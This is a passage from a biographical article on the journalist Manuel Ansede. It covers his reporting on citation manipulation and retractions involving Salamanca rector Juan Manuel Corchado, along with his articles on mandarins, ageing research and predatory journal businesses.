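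The accusations had little visible effect on his campaign. Three days after the first article, he appeared with the mayor of Salamanca and a regional minister to present a video game project with 2.5 million euros in public funding for the AIR Institute, a private body he had created. As a candidate, he told Salamanca RTV al Día (2024) that he wanted a new campus in a technology district, a doctoral school and two or three times as many students in Ávila. José María Díaz Mínguez, a professor of genetics, called the case "a flagrant case of academic fraud" and urged people to cast blank votes.

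Jordi Camí, a physician at Pompeu Fabra University and a leading Spanish commentator on research ethics, told Ansede in April that the evidence was overwhelming and very bad news for Salamanca. He said such practices were possible "because there is impunity". The electoral board declared Corchado rector-elect on 14 May (Universidad de Salamanca, 2024), and the regional government appointed him two days later. Ansede interviewed Camí again in November, after the retractions.

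### The ethics committee and two reports

The Spanish Research Ethics Committee advises the science ministry and cannot punish anyone. On 11 June 2024 it urged the University of Salamanca to use "its powers of inspection and sanction", according to the El País report that Soltan quotes. This put the university in the awkward position of being asked to investigate its own head.

The university commissioned a report from the historian Salvador Rus Rufino, whom El País described as an old acquaintance of Corchado who had publicly defended him. Rus Rufino presented his analysis on 9 September, and El País called it superficial and exculpatory. All 11 members of the committee rejected it as a missed opportunity to clarify the matter and again asked for a thorough and impartial check. According to Times Higher Education, Corchado told a local newspaper that he respected the opinion of an "independent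 expert committee".

The ethics committee had also commissioned a study from Martín-Martín and Emilio Delgado López-Cózar. They concluded that Corchado and his associates had "massively and irregularly" cited his papers, BISITE's papers and papers in ADCAIJ. They found these citations in the university's repository, in books from its own press, on ResearchGate and in conference proceedings from the publisher Springer Nature. Some of these outlets had little or no editorial control, and in others BISITE or other members of the university had exercised it. Some texts used dozens or even hundreds of references to support a single statement. In 36 conference papers, more than 30 references were identical.

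The two researchers also described a "concealment of information" after the press reports. Documents had disappeared from the repository, the university press and ResearchGate, and Corchado's Google Scholar profile was no longer public. El País reported that about 200 documents had been deleted and that the university's press and library service were ultimately responsible. If so, university employees had removed evidence that the university's own inquiry would have needed.

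Corchado called the accusations a "smear campaign" to force his resignation. He said that the study relied on imprecise databases with spurious data, that its authors had not given him a chance to respond, and that none of the actions could be considered criminal. The complaint about not being heard is fair. Martín-Martín had also supplied the calculations for the 2022 article, so the study was not a completely fresh look at the case. But the objection to the databases is weak, because the spurious data in Google Scholar were the subject of the study. His claim that none of the actions were criminal also does not settle whether they were honest.

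### The retractions

In October 2024 Springer Nature retracted 75 conference papers linked to Corchado's group, BISITE, 14 of them by Corchado himself. The publisher had found unusual citation behaviour and signs that someone had compromised the peer review. Chris Graf, its director of research integrity, said that professional or personal connections had interfered with the review. BISITE had organised many of the conferences. A spokesperson for the group called the accusations malicious and said the papers were a small part of Corchado's work, which does include more than 1,000 published articles.

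The retracted papers contained 1,772 citations to Corchado and 559 to ADCAIJ, or about 24 and 7 per paper. One paper cited him 200 times, and excluding it lowers his average to about 21. These averages are close to the 20 and 10 in the instructions that El País had reported. They are roughly what one would expect if many authors followed the instructions, though they cannot show that any particular author did. The retractions also weaken Corchado's appeal to the selective databases, because these papers had formally passed peer review at a major publisher.

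Felipe Meneguzzi, a professor of computing science at the University of Aberdeen who sat on the executive council of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had told Ansede in April that one of the group's conferences, PAAMS, had a reputation for being "a bit predatory". He said it would accept papers from "anyone with a pulse". In his view, Corchado was not unique and the problem was not confined to artificial intelligence, but it was easier to disguise there because the excitement about the field and the number of people publishing barely incremental work let researchers reach citation counts that would astonish colleagues elsewhere. Meneguzzi did find it unusual that such methods could help someone rise to the top of a prestigious European university.

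Ismael Ràfols, who studies research metrics at Leiden University, had never seen a case like it. He thought Corchado wanted to be a star in his field more than any particular advantage from the numbers, which would explain why someone might inflate a count that Spanish evaluators seldom used. According to El País, Corchado later deleted texts from his blog that had presented him as the fourth-best scientist in Spain.

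### Corchado as rector since 2024

The governing board of the Spanish rectors' conference responded to the retractions with a statement that did not name Corchado. The board regretted that recent reports of misconduct might damage the reputation of Spanish science. Corchado did not resign. In November 2025 the official gazette published an agreement between CSIC and the University of Salamanca that Corchado had signed for the university (BOE, 2025). In June 2026 he presented a review of his first two years in office, *Informe del Rector al Consejo Social* (2026), to the council that represents wider society in the university.

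Corchado does not appear to have faced a court ruling or a formal sanction from the University of Salamanca. On 25 November 2026 the university announced in *El rector de la USAL recibe la primera Distinción ‘Foro RRHH Salamanca’* that he had received an award from a local human resources forum for his work as rector.

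## Other subjects, individual prizes and public statements

Ansede also writes about farming, biology and medicine, subjects closer to his training as a vet. One of these articles won him an individual prize, unlike the 2021 award, which went to Materia's founding team. "El sabor de las mandarinas nació en un solo árbol" ("The taste of mandarins was born in a single tree") appeared in Materia on 8 February 2018 and dealt with the origin of the fruit's flavour.

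APAE, the Spanish association of agri-food journalists, chose the article as the best work in the fruit and vegetables category of its eighth awards. The general category went to David Centellas for a television report on Manchego cheese. According to eComercio Agrario, the jury included APAE's president, the director of the public broadcaster's farming programme *Agrosfera* and the head of communications at FEPEX, which represents Spanish fruit and vegetable exporters. APAE planned to present the prizes that October at Fruit Attraction, a trade fair in Madrid. Because the jury was drawn from farming journalism and the produce trade, the prize is better evidence of how well the article served readers in those fields than of the strength of the science behind it.

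### An interview on ageing

In December 2023, El País published Ansede's interview with Pura Muñoz Cánoves, a Spanish biologist known for her work on how muscle regenerates. She had joined Altos Labs, a company with a budget of about $3 billion that aims to rejuvenate human cells. *Manuel Ansede*, a profile on the longevity website Live Forever Club, credits him with the interview.

Altos builds on a discovery by Shinya Yamanaka, a Nobel laureate who advises the company. He found a way to return adult cells to an embryonic state, a process called reprogramming. An embryonic cell cannot do the work of a muscle or nerve cell, so a treatment would have to make cells younger without making them lose their specialized function. Results in mice were promising, with the animals living longer and showing signs of rejuvenation, according to a summary of the interview on InSpain.news, an English-language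 news site. Muñoz Cánoves had also repaired muscle in old mice with a different method, focused on how cells clean themselves and on removing damaged cells.

Live Forever Club's *El País interviews Altos Labs’ principal investigator Pura Muñoz Cánoves* (2023) summarises the interview. She said that Altos wanted to prevent or delay the diseases of old age by making cells more resilient to stress, and that it was not looking for a single pill. She also said that reversing these diseases was a long way off and that researchers still needed a safe way to reprogramme cells in people. InSpain.news adds that the drugs metformin and rapamycin have shown potential but that no cocktail against human ageing exists.

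She was bolder about how long people would live. Longevity Newsletter's *Pura Muñoz Cánoves, longevity researcher at Altos Labs* quotes her as saying that it would "not be very complicated" for people already born to reach 100, and that those born now could live longer still. She said rejuvenation was "not going to happen tomorrow", but she expected advances to build on one another and arrive faster than people thought. Results in mice cannot support such a forecast for humans, and she was describing the prospects of her own employer's field. Ansede did not make the forecast himself.

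### The business of publishing papers

Ansede's reporting on misconduct also covers the companies that make money from publishing research. On 4 June 2023, the English edition of El País ran his article about a scientist who was publishing a study every two days, under a headline that linked the story to "the darker side of science". *Factory-Farming of Articles*, published by iSchools, an international association of university information schools, cites the article in discussing mass-produced papers and the "mega-journals" that accept them. iSchools expects the practice to continue because it is profitable, and because reviewing papers carefully enough to catch fake research is expensive. It places ultimate responsibility on universities and governments that reward quantity, and suggests that judging quality properly might cost less in the long run than the damage done by fake scholarship.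 iSchools' conclusions fit the cases of Luque and Corchado well.

In February 2025, Ansede reported in *Scientific Fraud* (2025) that a "shady business network" was buying long-established Spanish journals, raising the fees researchers pay to publish in them, and publishing more studies with little regard for quality. Pakistani and Indonesian citizens apparently ran the network from a mansion on the outskirts of Birmingham, England, the headquarters of a firm called Oxbridge Publishing House.

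Buying a journal differs from running a paper mill because the owner can decide what the journal accepts, whereas a paper mill still has to get its studies into one. Buying an old title also saves years of work, since a new journal has to earn a reputation and a place in the databases before researchers will pay much to appear in it. A journal that doubles both its fees and its output takes in four times as much money. The authors need not be dishonest for this to work, since many may just need a publication and not know that the journal has changed hands.

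Large, well-known journals have a similar incentive. On 1 December 2026 the Argentine newspaper *La Nación* carried Ansede's (2026) article about *Scientific Reports*, *La mayor revista científica del mundo dispara las alarmas* (the world's largest scientific journal sets off alarms). Its publisher, Springer Nature, retracted the 75 papers linked to Corchado's group. The journal publishes 50,000 studies a year, about 137 a day and five times as many as *Science of the Total Environment* at its height. More than a million researchers have published in it, and it has brought in hundreds of millions of euros.

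The US National Library of Medicine, which runs the medical search engine PubMed, is reviewing the journal's quality standards because of this rapid growth. The review matters because medical researchers depend on the library's databases to find papers. The library has not yet made a finding against the journal, and rapid growth does not show that any particular study is bad.

The headline also includes the phrase "mamarrachos con IA", or ridiculous botched work made with AI. Editors often write newspaper headlines, so the harsh wording may not be Ansede's own. In earlier investigations, he reported Luque's account of polishing texts with ChatGPT and Meneguzzi's criticism of the standards of AI research. Ansede has made no known public statement of his own on the risks of AI.
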